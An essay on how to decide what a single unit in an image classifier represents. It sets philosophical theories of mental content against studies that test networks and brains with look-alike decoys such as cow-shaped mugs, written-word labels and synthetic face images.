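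Neander argues that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. Evolution favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the frog's state represents. It can't have favoured a response to nutritional value, because a fly's nutrients don't affect the frog's eyes and so no frog ever had such a response. The fact that small, dark, moving things were usually nutritious only explains why the response to them spread. A frog that responds to a small, dark, moving pellet is therefore representing it correctly. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which aren't small, dark, moving things.

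In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposes judging these answers by how well they fit our best scientific explanations of the frog's behaviour, rather than by intuition. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because the content it assigns to the frog's perception includes being frog food but leaves out being small, dark and moving. Neander likewise argues that vision science needs contents like "small, dark and moving", since it explains how animals detect visible features before it explains how they recognise anything hidden.

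Millikan's theory can also make contents too specific. A fly that carried an infection didn't help a frog, nor did a fly with a crow standing beside it. Critics say that, on this theory, the frog's state should mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude general background conditions such as gravity, because they don't explain the success of the systems that use the state. Artiga accepts this but doubts it is enough, because the fly's nutritional value, small size and lack of poison were all specific causes of success.

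The cow unit's consumers are the later layers that turn its activity into an answer. Training rewarded the answer "cow" when the photograph was of a cow, so on Millikan's theory the unit plausibly represents cows and is wrong about the mug. On Neander's theory, the unit would represent the visible features that training made it respond to, perhaps a bulky brown body with four legs and horns. If the mug has enough of those features, the unit is right about it.

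The content Neander's theory suggests is still about the outside world. "Brown, horned, four-legged thing" describes an object in front of the camera, not a pattern of pixels. A unit with this content would represent the mug correctly but misrepresent a patch of noise that triggered it. The label "cow look" can obscure this difference because it might refer either to an object's shape and colour or to the arrangement of the image.

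The two theories diverge further when a model learns a shortcut. Suppose one agency supplied all the cow photographs and put its watermark in the corner of each, and a unit fires at the watermark. Millikan's theory seems to make "cow" the unit's content, because the later layers succeeded due to there being a cow in the picture, while Neander's makes it "watermark". An interpretability researcher would surely prefer "watermark", since it lets them predict what the unit will do with an unmarked photograph.

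Pietroski used a story with the same structure against Millikan's theory. Imaginary creatures called kimu acquire a brain state that responds to red and leads them uphill at dawn to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan accepts that her theory gives the state a content like "fewer snorf this way". But kimu would join a crowd of snorf around a red flag, which the label "red" explains more easily.

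Neander's approach has the opposite limitation. If a state can only represent what its producer can respond to, it is hard to see how anything could represent a hidden property, such as being a cow rather than just looking like one. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states, so other states could have deeper contents, but how those arise would need a separate explanation. The theory may suit units that respond to shapes and textures better than units that combine a picture with a caption or a name.

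### Why the fly and not the retinal image

Even "small dark moving thing" refers to something in the pond. But a frog that responds to flies also responds to the images they cast on its retina, so we still face the distality problem of explaining why the frog's internal state represents the fly and not the image.

The problem led Dretske to revise his theory. He considered ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. In that case the magnets are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and their evolution doesn't seem to determine which function they have.

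Dretske answered that a system can represent distant things if it can keep learning new ways to detect them. A person can learn to recognise a cow by its outline, its smell, its bell or a neighbour's remark. No fixed list of stimuli covers all the ways she might learn, so the function of her internal state isn't to indicate the stimuli on any such list. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. For most neural networks, learning ends when engineers stop training and freeze the weights. After that, the set of possible images that trigger a unit is fixed, although it may be far too large to write down.

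Millikan can say that retinal images don't feed frogs. But flies wouldn't have fed frogs either if no image had reached the retina, so perhaps the image belongs in the content too. Artiga explains how Millikan's theory can exclude it. We take it as given that the frog's internal state has occurred, and ask what else had to be true for the consumer, the system that uses the state, to succeed. A fly still had to be there, but the image mattered only because it produced the state, so the image isn't part of the content.

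Neander adds a condition about means and ends. Evolution favoured responding to retinal images because that was a means of responding to objects in the pond, and not the other way round, so the state represents the objects.

Peter Schulte, in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), looks for an answer in perceptual constancy, the ability to register an object's real size, shape or colour while the stimulation at the senses varies. A cow 40 metres away casts an image a quarter as tall as it would at 10 metres, but we see an animal of the same size because the visual system also uses cues to distance. If many different retinal images produce the same state, and the object's size is what unites them, we have a reason to say that the state has the function of responding to that size.

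Constancy suggests a test for the cow unit, but a steady response isn't enough, because a unit that ignored size altogether would respond in the same way to a cow at 10 metres, a cow at 40 metres and a ten-centimetre mug. A more revealing test keeps the cow-shaped patch the same and changes the cues around it, for instance by putting a teaspoon beside it. If the unit is part of a system that works out real size, its response should fall. Even then, constancy helps only with the horizontal candidates. A unit with perfect constancy might still represent "cow-shaped object" instead of "cow", because a life-size fibreglass cow has the same size and shape as a real one from every angle.

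Purely informational theories have more trouble here, for the same reason that firing rates couldn't favour "cow" over "cow look" as the label. Artiga and Sebastián show that we recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, and recognise those by detecting certain features, so a rule that picks the strongest correlation may even imply that what is represented is activity in another part of the brain.

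They suggest that function could solve this, since a state could correlate best with its nearest cause and still have the function of representing something further away. They admit that somebody would have to show in detail how function picks out the right distance. They also point out that, if function can do this, it is unclear how much the explanation still needs information.

### Training as a source of function

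Teleosemantics doesn't require evolution, so it might still apply to a network, which has no ancestors that survived by recognising cows. Papineau appealed to learning and Dretske to conditioning, and Garson has argued that the selective retention of connections in a brain could also create functions. The 2022 revision of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) considers it plausible that most concepts get their functions in ways like these rather than directly from natural selection.

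Nicholas Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is the easiest to apply to a trained model. Shea calls an outcome a task function if a system produces it reliably in a range of circumstances and some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised it. A state represents a condition if the correlation between the two directly explains how the system performs the task.

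Our classifier reliably answers "cow" to photographs of cows, and feedback during training stabilised those answers. The unit contributes to them because its activity correlates with cows. Its correlation with the cow look matters only because the look correlates with cows, so the correlation with cows is the more direct explanation. On this description of the task, the unit represents cows and is wrong about the mug. But we could also describe the task as matching human annotators' answers, or as answering "cow" to cow-like pictures. The last description would favour the label "cow-like", and the feedback fits all three.

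John and Steve apply this idea to interpretability. John suggests that training might have optimised an activation vector to fire exactly when horses are present. The vector would then represent horses even if it sometimes fired at other things, just as a heart is for pumping even if it sometimes stops. Researchers would have to study the training pressures as well as the finished network to find out what a vector represents. John claims only that this theory deals with misrepresentation, which purely correlational methods don't address, not that it is the right theory.

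One reader questions whether training puts pressure on individual components at all. A network could recognise horses perfectly with components that detect things like "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. The usual training methods do adjust each weight according to its effect on the model's errors, so they put some pressure on every neuron. But that pressure depends on what the other neurons do, and it needn't make any of them detect something with a simple name.

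The units of a sparse autoencoder come from a separate training process, which rewarded reconstructing the model's activity accurately with few active units, not recognising cows. If a unit's history determines its function, its function is to help describe the model's activity. To say that the unit represents cows, a researcher has to connect it to something that the model's own training shaped to recognise cows.

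A philosopher might also object that a trained network's functions come from the people who chose the photographs and wrote the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory meant to explain where content first comes from can't rely on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. This matters less for labelling units, because a researcher can accept that a model's contents derive partly from ours and still want to know what those contents are.

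### When training contained no decoys

The harder problem is that our classifier's training history may not favour either label. Suppose the training set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them show cows, and all of those 1,000, but no others, show something that looks like a cow. Whenever training strengthened the unit's response to a cow, it also strengthened its response to something that looked like a cow, so the record of successes and failures is the same for "cow" and "cow-looking thing".

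A reader of John and Steve's dialogue raises an objection about a horse detector that fires at a cow at night. If none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, there was no selection against horse detectors that fired at one, so it is hard to see how past selection could make the firing a malfunction.

History counts against some labels. In a footnote on "mosquito or pellet", Artiga observes that pellets played no part in the evolution of dragonflies, so one might as well propose "mosquito or flying pig". Ruling out such artificial combinations is a general problem in philosophy, and he thinks it's unfair to expect theories of content in particular to solve it. By the same reasoning, we can set aside "cow or mug" for a model whose training set had no mugs. But we can't set aside "cow-looking thing", because every cow in the training set looked like a cow.

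Whether the causal reply that worked for hearts also works here depends on where the labels came from. If annotators labelled the photographs by eye, being a cow affected the label only through looking like one, and they would also have typed "cow" for a convincing fibreglass animal. If a farmer instead labelled the photographs from a register of ear tags, a fibreglass cow would have received a different label, and training would have penalised the model for answering "cow", although no fibreglass cow ever appeared. In the second case we have a better reason to say that training rewarded the model for recognising cows. The photographs and labels could be identical in both cases, so a researcher who has only the dataset couldn't tell which method was used.

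Adding decoys to the training set gives clearer evidence. Suppose the engineers include 50 photographs of cow-shaped mugs labelled "mug", and the unit stops firing at 45 of them by the end of training. Training pushed the unit away from firing at mugs, so the five remaining responses look like errors. If the engineers had labelled the mugs "cow", training would have favoured the broader category. Researchers who can inspect or repeat the training can look for such cases, but the data will never include every possible decoy.

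The reader who raised the objection suggests looking to future selection instead. If firing at the cow in the dark leads someone to die young, or if the firing stops after a friend corrects her, the response was a malfunction because it was going to be selected against. If nothing ever discourages it, the reader would call the component a "horse or cow at night" detector. Similarly, our classifier's response to the mug would be a mistake if later training removed it.

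This proposal can decide between labels that fit past training equally well, but it has the odd consequence that whether a classifier made a mistake can depend on what happens to it later. Two identical copies of the classifier might both fire at the mug. If one owner deletes their copy the next day and the other retrains theirs to ignore mugs, the proposal implies that only the second copy made a mistake, although the two were identical when they fired. A researcher auditing a model today would also have to predict what its owners will do with it.

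The reader who proposed the torch test leaves out history and counts a response as mistaken if and only if it causes the system to make bad predictions. On this account, choosing one concept over another is only choosing a label, so the error lies in what the system then expects. This reader also doubts that usefulness to our ancestors explains perceptual error, since we can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never affected anyone's survival.

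The prediction-based criterion is attractive for interpretability because researchers can apply it without knowing how the model was trained. They can record what a video model predicts will appear from another angle and compare it with the next frame. If the unit's activity makes the model predict the far side of a cow, and the next frame shows a handle, the model made an error. Researchers compare predicted pixels with actual ones, so they don't have to decide beforehand what the unit means.

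Using bad predictions to identify errors doesn't work for classifiers that output only a name, and it has two other limits. A bad prediction can come from a false belief about cows rather than from mistaking the mug for a cow. A decoy that matched a cow in every observation the model ever made would never produce a bad prediction, so the response to it would never count as an error. In the discussion, John says his own view is close to that of a reader who suspects that all his beliefs are about past, present and future observations. On that view, "cow" and "cow-looking thing" differ only if some possible observation could reveal the difference.

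### Is the label only a gloss?

Perhaps the unit has no single correct label. Frances Egan defends such a view about the brain, and Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument in order to answer it. On Egan's view, a complete explanation of a cognitive ability has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the facts about what its states normally vary with in the environment. She treats content as a *gloss*, an informal description that helps readers see how the explanation relates to the ability they wanted to understand.

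A neuroscientist may report, for instance, that a state represents faces. The state also varies with "face-like shape" and "two dots above a curved line", so she could have used either of those labels instead. According to Egan, she chooses "face" because it communicates best. Content would be part of the explanation itself only if scientists distinguished states partly by their contents and a natural relation determined those contents independently of anyone's purposes. Egan thinks neither condition holds.

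On this view, we know everything relevant about the classifier's unit once we know how it computes its activation, what it responds to and what it does downstream. The label "cow" is convenient on a farm but misleading in a gift shop, and responding to the mug is a mistake only relative to what we want from the model. The view is modest and practical, but accepting it means giving up on finding out whether the model itself has mistaken the mug for a cow.

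Heemskerk replies with Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and hue. They modelled each cell's response using the inner product of those numbers with an axis specific to the cell. One type of cell mostly tracked shape and the other mostly tracked appearance. Heemskerk argues that since both types compute an inner product, Chang and Tsao must have distinguished them by what the cells represent.

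Egan could answer that inner products with different axes are different functions, just as two neurons in the same network layer compute different functions because their weights differ. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the values on each axis, and that the facial features to which the cells respond explain them. This is a fair point about explanation, but Egan's third component, the facts about what the states vary with, may already cover it.

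In the more useful part of the reply, Heemskerk limits content to what earlier stages of the system can detect and later stages can decode. For example, a neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, while the neurons it connects to treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter can use the recording to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the system can't, so the difference isn't part of what the neuron represents for that system. Likewise, if a probe can read "cow" from a layer but the later layers can't, "cow" isn't part of what that layer represents for the model.

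This version of realism doesn't justify the everyday label. Heemskerk holds that Chang and Tsao's cells represent a precisely defined set of facial shapes, and accepts that calling them representations of faces is a gloss. He also grants that the brain's own method of decoding needs further testing. By this standard, a unit in an ordinary classifier probably represents some combination of shape and texture that later layers use, and "cow" is our name for it. For the label "cow" to be true, a unit would have to belong to a system that can detect and use evidence that distinguishes cows from things that only look like them.

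### The mug under each theory

Before testing a label with decoys, a researcher should therefore state which standard of correctness it relies on. The standards require different evidence, such as where the training labels came from, what later layers require or what the model predicts. The table applies each standard to the classifier that never saw a mug in training.

| Theory | What the unit represents | Is firing at the mug a mistake? | What the answer depends on |
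|---|---|---|---|
| Information (early Dretske) | Whatever its firing guarantees | No | Which decoys are around |
| Strongest correlation (Usher) | Probably the cow look | No, if the mug has that look | How reliably each candidate triggers the unit |
| Function of indicating (later Dretske) | Cow or cow look | Unclear | Whether the system can keep learning new ways to detect cows |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Cow or cow look | Unclear | How we break the connection between cows and the unit |
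| Needs of consumers (Millikan) | Cow | Yes | What later layers needed in order to succeed |
| Function of responding (Neander) | Thing with a cow's visible features | No, if the mug has enough of them | Which features training made the unit respond to |
| Task functions (Shea) | Cow, if the task is recognising cows | Yes, on that description | How we describe the task |
| Future selection | Whatever later training leaves in place | Only if later training removes the response | What the owners do with the model |
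| Prediction | No fixed label | Only if it leads to bad predictions | Whether the model predicts more than a name |
| Gloss (Egan) | Whatever it is useful to call it | Only relative to our purposes | What we want from the model |
| Encoding and decoding (Heemskerk) | Features the model can detect and use | Probably not | Which differences later layers can use |

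## Building look-alikes that separate kind from appearance

To test the "cow" unit, a researcher needs pictures of something that looks like a cow but isn't one. A single cow-shaped mug isn't enough. If the unit responds less to the mug than to a cow, the handle, the glaze or the table under the mug could be the reason. If it responds strongly, it might respond to any mug. Researchers therefore use matched sets of three pictures: the thing itself (a cow), an ordinary object of another kind (a plain mug), and an object of that other kind that looks like the thing (a cow-shaped mug). They can then check whether the unit's response to the cow-shaped mug is closer to its response to the cow, which shares its appearance, or to the plain mug, which shares its kind.

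### Nine animals, nine objects and nine look-alikes

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) built nine of these triads, 27 images in all, for *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*. Besides the cow and the mugs, one triad had a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring, and another had a duck, a kettle and a duck-shaped kettle. Each look-alike matched the ordinary object in size and use, and shared features with the animal, such as eyes, a mouth or limbs.

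The researchers showed the images to people and to two image classifiers from 2014, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Both networks had learned 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million photographs. About 40% of the categories were animals, but nobody had trained the networks to tell living things from objects.

For each image, the researchers recorded the activations in a network's last layer. They then computed 1 − *r* for each of the 351 pairs of images, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of activations, so pairs with similar activations get a number near zero. They compared these numbers with two idealised patterns. The *animacy model* groups the look-alikes with the ordinary objects, because neither is alive, while the *appearance model* groups them with the animals. The two models barely correlate (*r* = 0.07), so a network's responses can fit one without fitting the other.

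People arranged the images on a screen, placing similar ones close together, which gave the researchers a distance for every pair. They also viewed the images in a brain scanner. In some runs they judged whether each image showed a living animal, and in others whether it looked like an animal.

| Source of the responses | Correlation with the animacy model | Correlation with the appearance model |
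|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19, last layer | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet, last layer | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Both networks grouped the cow mug with the mugs. People's judgements reflected both kind and appearance, with more weight on kind. But brain scans showed that activity in ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects, fitted the appearance model better than the animacy model across all 16 participants taken together. The region still grouped the cow mug with cows even when the task was to report that it wasn't a living animal. In the front part of the region, the response to the duck-shaped kettle was measurably closer to the duck than to other animals, but not measurably closer to the plain kettle than to other objects.

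### Reading the result

The brain scans are easier to interpret because the participants could also say what they were looking at. They could report that the mug wasn't alive while this part of their visual cortex responded to it much as it would to a cow, so the region's response wasn't their final judgment. The region may represent animal appearance, or it may misclassify the mug as an animal, with other regions correcting the error. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) measured the timing with electrodes on the scalp. The earliest responses to animal-shaped objects closely resembled responses to animals. Signals reflecting what the objects really were came later and were weaker, an order that fits both interpretations.

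Bracci and colleagues suggest that the bias may have helped our ancestors, since missing a lion is more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one. If so, the response to the mug would probably be a false alarm about an animal under Millikan's theory, but an accurate response to animal features under Neander's.

The networks' last layers may have been tracking the look of a mug, though they clearly weren't tracking a crude animal look. A comparison of raw pixels gives some evidence for this. Each look-alike was closer to its matching object than to the other objects, but no closer to its matching animal than to the other animals. The triads therefore matched look-alikes to objects more closely than to animals, at least pixel by pixel.

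Another reason for caution is that Bracci and colleagues report a preference for the animacy model in every layer of the networks, including the early ones. Early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and are unlikely to recognise living things, so the animals and objects in these pictures probably differed in some simple visual way. However, neither model correlated with activity in the primary visual cortex, which the researchers took as a sign that simple features weren't driving their results.

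The study also compared patterns across whole layers, while a label such as "cow" applies to a single unit. A layer can group the cow mug with other mugs even if its "cow" unit fires strongly, because hundreds of other units may be responding to the handle and glaze.

### Shape against texture

Texture could explain the networks' behaviour particularly well. A cow-shaped mug has roughly the shape of a cow but the texture of a mug, and a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues suggested that image classifiers go mainly by texture. They used software to repaint images in the textures of others, producing, for instance, a boat with the texture of a chair. The classifiers tended to choose the category that matched the texture, while people tended to choose the one that matched the shape.

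*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes three flaws in this design. The "texture" also carried colour and fragments of shape, such as parts of outlines. The software spread it over the background as well as the object, so the classifiers received more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

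Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy models and people kept. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, and shuffled tiles of the picture to suppress shape. A coarse 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A conventionally trained ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the coarse shuffle, but only 28% with the fine one. With the fine shuffle, people kept 76%, a ResNet50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network of the same general type, kept 65%.

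They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. The evidence against a simple texture bias is good, but the size of the drop to 28% is harder to interpret because shuffling also adds artificial edges between tiles. The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet50 classified with high confidence, so harder photographs might give a different balance of cues.

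Shape and texture are both part of a cow's appearance, so testing one against the other can't by itself show whether a unit tracks cows. The test does help make a label based on appearance more precise. For example, "responds to cow-like muzzles and legs" lets us predict more about the unit's response to new images than "responds to the cow look" does.

Look-alikes also let researchers check whether a preference for texture explains why networks group cow mugs with mugs. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) did this in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, using 33 animals, 33 animal-shaped objects and 33 ordinary objects. They mainly tested AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier from 2012. In Geirhos's experiment, AlexNet had classified by shape in 42.9% of its decisions. Training on images whose textures no longer revealed the category raised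 that figure to about 73%. If texture preference explained the grouping, this retraining should have moved the animal-shaped objects closer to the animals, but it barely changed the result.

| Network | Correlation with the animacy model | Correlation with the appearance model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard training | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on altered textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on more everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
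| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet, retrained on animals versus objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, retrained to count animal-shaped objects as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet, retrained to count animal-shaped objects as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The grouping reversed only when the network was retrained to classify animal-shaped objects as animals. This was partly built into the setup, since that network's last layer had just two outputs and it was trained which one to use. But the effect also held for images outside the training set.

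The network retrained to distinguish animals from objects saw no animal-shaped objects during retraining, so the labels didn't determine where a cow mug belonged. It nevertheless grouped the look-alikes with the objects. Retraining reduced the distance between look-alikes and ordinary objects from 0.77 to 0.38, where 1 is a network's average distance between two images. So a network can learn to classify look-alikes correctly without being trained on them for that purpose. It may still do this by recognising how manufactured things look.

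### Models that learn from captions

CLIP, which learned by matching images to their accompanying text, fits both models about equally well. This may be because it represents both the animal and the object, rather than because it fails to identify a cow mug. Duyck and colleagues gave the nine original look-alikes to a program that writes captions from CLIP's activations, and it described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it. Seven of the nine captions named both an animal and an object, though only four made clear that the object was animal-shaped. One described a large owl sitting on a table. Training on captions could encourage a model to represent both the animal and the object.

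Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested CLIP more directly. They collected about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of look-alikes in 16 categories, including dogs, spiders, cars and houses. The look-alikes were toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances. The researchers compared each image with two phrases, such as one for a real dog and one for an object that looks like a dog. CLIP's best accuracy was 81%, while always answering "look-alike" would be right about 58% of the time.

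They then looked for a direction in CLIP's activations that separates look-alikes from real things. For each category *k*, they subtracted the average activations for real things from the average for look-alikes:

*d*ₖ = mean(look-alikes) − mean(real things).

To test the method on dogs, they averaged these differences over the 15 other categories and measured how far each dog picture lay along the resulting direction. This classified 87.8% of images correctly across the categories, using the best of several thresholds they tried. Part of what distinguishes a toy dog from a dog therefore also distinguishes a toy car from a car.

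That shared part could still reflect appearance. Cohen and colleagues varied material, colour, viewpoint and lighting to reduce such cues, but toys, statues and drawings may have plainer backgrounds, simpler outlines or smoother surfaces than real things. Their dataset also has no matching ordinary objects, such as a plain toy block to compare with a toy dog and a real dog. Including these would have let them check whether the direction marks things that look like something else or just marks toys.

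### An index for a single unit

A simple index can apply the logic of the triad to one unit. Let *T* be its activation for the thing, *O* for the ordinary object and *L* for the look-alike. Then

look-alike index = (*L* − *O*) / (*T* − *O*).

The index is 0 if the unit responds to the look-alike as it does to the ordinary object, and 1 if it responds as it does to the thing. Suppose a "cow" unit's activation is 8.0 for a cow, 1.0 for a plain mug and 6.6 for a cow-shaped mug. The index is (6.6 − 1.0) / (8.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, so most of what raises the unit's response to a cow is also present in the cow-shaped mug. An index of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the unit's content is appearance. As with any response to a decoy, the unit could still be a poor cow detector.

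The index is unreliable if the unit barely distinguishes the thing from the ordinary object. Suppose a second triad's activations are 1.2 for the thing, 1.0 for the object and 0.6 for the look-alike. Its index is −2.0, although all three activations are small. Averaging the two triads' indices gives −0.6, which describes neither triad. Averaging the activations first and then computing one index gives 0.72, which is more sensible because the second triad contributes little to either difference. A researcher should also report the raw activations, since a unit that has reached its maximum for both the cow and the mug will score 1 even if its input was much stronger for the cow.

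### Choosing the controls

A look-alike has to belong clearly to one kind and not the other. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test of visual mistakes in models that combine images and text, sets out useful rules for choosing look-alikes. The object must be recognisable for what it is, but easy to mistake at a glance for something else. That other thing must not appear in the picture, which rules out a cow-shaped mug in front of a real cow. The object must also not be an example of the thing it resembles. A wolf-like dog is a poor decoy for "canine" because it is a canine.

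The researcher also has to decide which difference in kind to test. A cow differs from a cow-shaped mug in being alive, but also in being able to move and act. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) used 128 images to study five such properties separately, including "being alive" and "looking like an animal". A robot cow that walks around a field would separate being alive from being able to move, whereas a mug lacks both.

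The researcher can next break the link between kind and incidental cues by photographing the cow-shaped mug in a meadow and a live cow against a plain backdrop. If the unit responds more to the mug in the meadow, the original index partly measured the background. A duck-shaped mug is another useful control. If it excites the "cow" unit as much as the cow-shaped mug does, the unit may respond to animal features in general, or to unusual mugs.

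In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) controlled simple visual features much more tightly by using an image generator to make pictures that look like a dog one way up and a boot when rotated. The pixels are the same, so colour, texture and curvature hardly change. In one experiment, people found a target 108 milliseconds faster when the other pictures differed from it in apparent animacy, even though the trials used the same set of pictures in different orientations. Plain silhouettes gave no such advantage, so orientation alone didn't explain the effect. Researchers could show these images to a network to test whether a "dog" unit responds to the overall look of a dog or to simpler features. But neither orientation shows a real dog, so the method can't separate dogs from things that look like dogs.

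Some controls should contain nothing that resembles the thing. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) show in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* that results can be misleading without such controls. They showed six models photographs of everyday objects in which people see a face, such as electrical outlets, and asked whether each face was human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. For 400 faces that people had judged non-human, they also showed the models three controls from the same photographs: a patch of background, the face with its tiles shuffled, and a flat patch of the face's average colour.

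| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |

The table gives the share of images that four of the models called human. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar shares for the face-like regions, but only LLaVA-1.5's answer depended on the face. Qwen2-VL also called every flat patch of colour human and gave the same answer when given no image.

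The wording of the question also mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave only the category names, without describing them as kinds of face, LLaVA-1.5 called 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds human. These models are small and far behind the best current systems, and the study recorded their answers, not their internal features. A researcher can still use the same controls to test a unit. If the model takes text as well as images, she should also vary the question while keeping the image fixed.

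### How many look-alikes are enough

The number of look-alikes needed depends on how much the responses vary and how precise the conclusion has to be. If a unit fires at about half of the look-alikes, the 95% margin of error on that rate is roughly 33 percentage points with nine look-alikes, as in Bracci's study, about 17 with 33, as in Duyck's, and about 5 with 400. If the index varies between triads with a standard deviation of 0.3, nine triads are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.23 at the same confidence level, and getting to within 0.05 takes about 140. A few dozen triads are therefore enough to distinguish an index of 0.8 from one of 0.2, but not from one of 0.7.

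These figures assume that the look-alikes are independent. From a hundred photographs of the same cow-shaped mug, the researcher learns a lot about that mug but little about other decoys. She should use many different objects, made of different materials and resembling a cow in different ways. Chen and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of their 400 images, keeping each face-like region together with its own controls. For triads, the researcher would resample whole triads. She should also choose the look-alikes before seeing how the unit responds to them, or she may keep the ones that support her label.

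### Written words as decoys

A decoy can look nothing like the real thing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, OpenAI researchers found units in an early version of CLIP that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, an image of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, much like the Halle Berry neuron found in humans. These responses are evidence against any label that describes the unit by a single appearance.

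It also makes CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. When they added dollar signs to a picture of a poodle, a unit associated with finance became active and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

The triad would be an iPod, a plain apple, and an apple with a note that reads "iPod". An apple with a blank note would show whether the paper has an effect, and an apple with a note naming a different object would show whether the presence of writing does. A high index for an "iPod" unit would rule out the label "iPod look", because the written word doesn't look like an iPod.

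This case also differs from the cow mug, which a network correctly classifies as a mug, because CLIP's answer changed along with the finance unit's activity. That makes it more plausible that the model made a mistake. But CLIP learned to match images with captions, and people who photograph something with a note saying "iPod" on it may well mention an iPod in the caption. If a unit serves to predict what a caption would mention, its response to the note could be correct.

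OpenAI attributed the weakness to CLIP's joint training on images and text. Newer models may be better at distinguishing a written word from the object it names, so anyone relying on this result for a current model should repeat the test, which needs little more than a pen and paper.

### Face neurons and images that aren't faces

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, scored each neuron by

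(*F* − *N*) / (*F* + *N*),

where *F* and *N* are its average firing rates for faces and for other objects, minus its background rate. They counted it as a face neuron if the score was above 0.5, which for positive rates means that it responded more than three times as strongly to faces. That score has the same weakness as a "cow" label based on top photographs.

The researchers therefore used an algorithm that gradually altered synthetic images to make each neuron fire more. For one neuron, human faces raised the firing rate by 26 spikes a second, the final synthetic images raised it by 64, and other objects lowered it by 4. The look-alike index for this neuron is (64 + 4) / (26 + 4), or about 2.3, so the synthetic images excited it more than twice as much as faces did, relative to other objects.

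People who saw the images mostly didn't describe them as faces. For 39 images made with face neurons, the most common word was "monkey", at 14% of the answers, while "face" made up 4%. People's descriptions of these images scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning to their descriptions of face photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Descriptions of ordinary objects scored 0.42, and descriptions of other face photographs scored 0.57. The image generator's unrealistic style doesn't fully explain the low score, because real faces redrawn in that style scored 0.50.

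Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, not to faces as a category. The strong responses to images that people don't see as faces support this. However, the neurons belonged to monkeys, while people described the images. The most common description was "monkey", so a monkey might have seen some of these images as faces. The neurons could also represent faces and misrepresent the synthetic images as faces. These images are a much harder test than a cow-shaped mug because the algorithm selects them for the response they produce, not for their resemblance to a face.

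## Editing and optimising inputs

A cow-shaped mug differs from a live cow in many ways, and a researcher can control for only some of them by choosing other objects. With editing software, she can change one part of a photograph, for instance by erasing a cow's horns, and see how the "cow" unit's activation changes. An input altered in one chosen respect, with the rest held as fixed as possible, is called a counterfactual input. She can also choose an activation and have an algorithm search for an image that produces it, which can turn up images nobody would have thought to try.

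### The effect of a concept on an activation

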